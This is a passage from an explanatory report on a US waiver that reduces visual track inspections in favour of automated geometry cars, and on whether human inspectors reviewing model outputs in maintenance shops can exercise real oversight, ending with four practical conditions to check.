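The union compares the first column with the last, which shows inspectors on BNSF finding about ten times as many defects as the machines. But the machines look only for geometry defects, and on BNSF they found 4.6 times as many of those as the inspectors did. The inspectors found more of the serious geometry defects there, at least 42 compared with 10. Inspectors and machines covered the track at different times and frequencies, so none of these ratios is a detection rate.

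BMWED also says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of all track defects. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a policy statement from a federation of transport unions, shows that this is the share of defect types (6 of the 23 that railroads must inspect for), not of individual defects. The union's case looks stronger when individual defects are counted. If the machines reported only geometry defects and nobody counted a defect twice, about 89% of the defects reported on BNSF were of other types.

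Union Pacific replies that the counts exaggerate the danger, since crews could safely handle 96% of the inspectors' findings on its waiver routes through routine maintenance. The railroads also argue that a failing tie or shifting ballast, the stone under the track, eventually disturbs the track geometry, which the machine will detect. That works only if the geometry changes early enough for a monthly run to catch it, and a broken rail or a washout can derail a train long before then.

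The most important figure for this decision is how many dangerous defects the second weekly inspection finds that the first inspection and the geometry car would have missed or found too late. Neither side has published it. Reports under the waiver could provide it, because railroads have to state when and why they make each inspection. However, as the Federal Railroad Administration points out, a railroad can't show that reducing inspections is safe without reducing them.

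Some railroads are being cautious. Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026, and two of this year's four derailments near there happened after that date. But Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region, so the two derailments are not evidence of whether fewer inspections are safe. Union Pacific says it inspects more than the waiver requires, although BMWED says the company has cut its regular visual inspections to one a week. Both could be true if the company has added special inspections.

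A GO Transit commuter train derailed near Toronto's Union Station on 2 February 2026 because screws that held the rail in place were missing, loose or degraded across nine consecutive ties. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reports the operator's finding that routine visual inspections can't reliably show how firmly screws are holding. Annual geometry tests were too infrequent to reveal the gradual loosening. Loose fasteners are on the union's list of defects that need a human inspector, but an inspector may need to test the screws as well as look at them.

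The regulator's position has shifted in the railroads' favour. In 2022 it refused BNSF's request to expand an earlier programme, but a federal court later ordered it to allow the expansion (Trains, *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*). The regulator had also told Congress that visual inspections were necessary because no combination of available technologies could detect every kind of defect (Railway Age, *FRA to Congress*).

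After the waiver's first year, the agency will consider whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. It can also suspend the waiver for any railroad at any time over safety concerns. The *Secure Tracks Act*, proposed by Senators Baldwin and Hawley, would create new legal requirements for visual inspection. BMWED says the bill would make the twice-weekly inspections a legal requirement.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

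Some critics argue that human oversight rules protect companies and agencies more than the public. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility for its errors to the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

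Green writes about government decisions, but inspection has similar cases. The Arkansas department dismissed the Memphis bridge inspector despite his complaint about unsafe equipment. By contrast, when inspectors misread images of the United flight 1175 fan blade, the NTSB blamed their lack of formal training. Training could prevent another such error, whereas dismissing the inspectors would have left their successors just as untrained.

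The main reply to Green is that someone has to be answerable for releasing a part, and that a signature in aviation carries real authority. US airlines must have procedures to ensure that only the inspection unit's management, or a senior manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector on a required inspection. EU Regulation 376/2014 limits employers' power to punish staff over information in safety reports, except in serious cases such as wilful misconduct. Few of the officials Green describes have comparable protection.

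This reply is persuasive when the inspector has the time and evidence to decide, but much weaker if a company adds a model, halves the inspection time and leaves the same person's name on the form. EASA seems to recognize the problem, since it warned in its September 2026 summary that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Green would keep human review, but he wants organizations to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. In a maintenance shop, that evidence would include r and w.

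### Four conditions to check

A duty holder, the organization legally responsible for safety, can check whether its inspectors are able to do what their signatures imply.

A shop should first record how long inspectors spend on each case. NTSB investigators concluded that a BNSF inspector's workload probably caused him to miss track defects before an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that three people died and that the regulator had no rule on inspectors' workloads. Even without such a rule, a shop's software can log how long each image stays open. If inspectors took 20 seconds per image in the trial and now take eight, the r and w measured in the trial no longer describe their work.

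Inspectors also need the power to stop a release. The procedure may grant it, but a manager can better judge whether inspectors have it in practice by checking who lifted the last few holds they placed on parts, and on what evidence. If production managers lifted most of them, the inspector's signature is largely a formality. Outside contractors who review images need the same power written into their contracts.

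The shop can check whether reviewers have enough access to the part by counting how often they ask for another picture or a second test, and how often they get it in time. If reviewers never ask, that is also worth investigating, since they may have learned that nobody answers their requests.

The last condition is that the shop must not penalize inspectors for overriding the model in good faith. If two inspectors each send a sound blade for an unnecessary eddy current test, one because the model flagged it and the other because they saw a mark the model hadn't flagged, the shop should treat them the same. It should also check bonuses and performance reviews for targets that reward agreeing with the model or reporting few defects.
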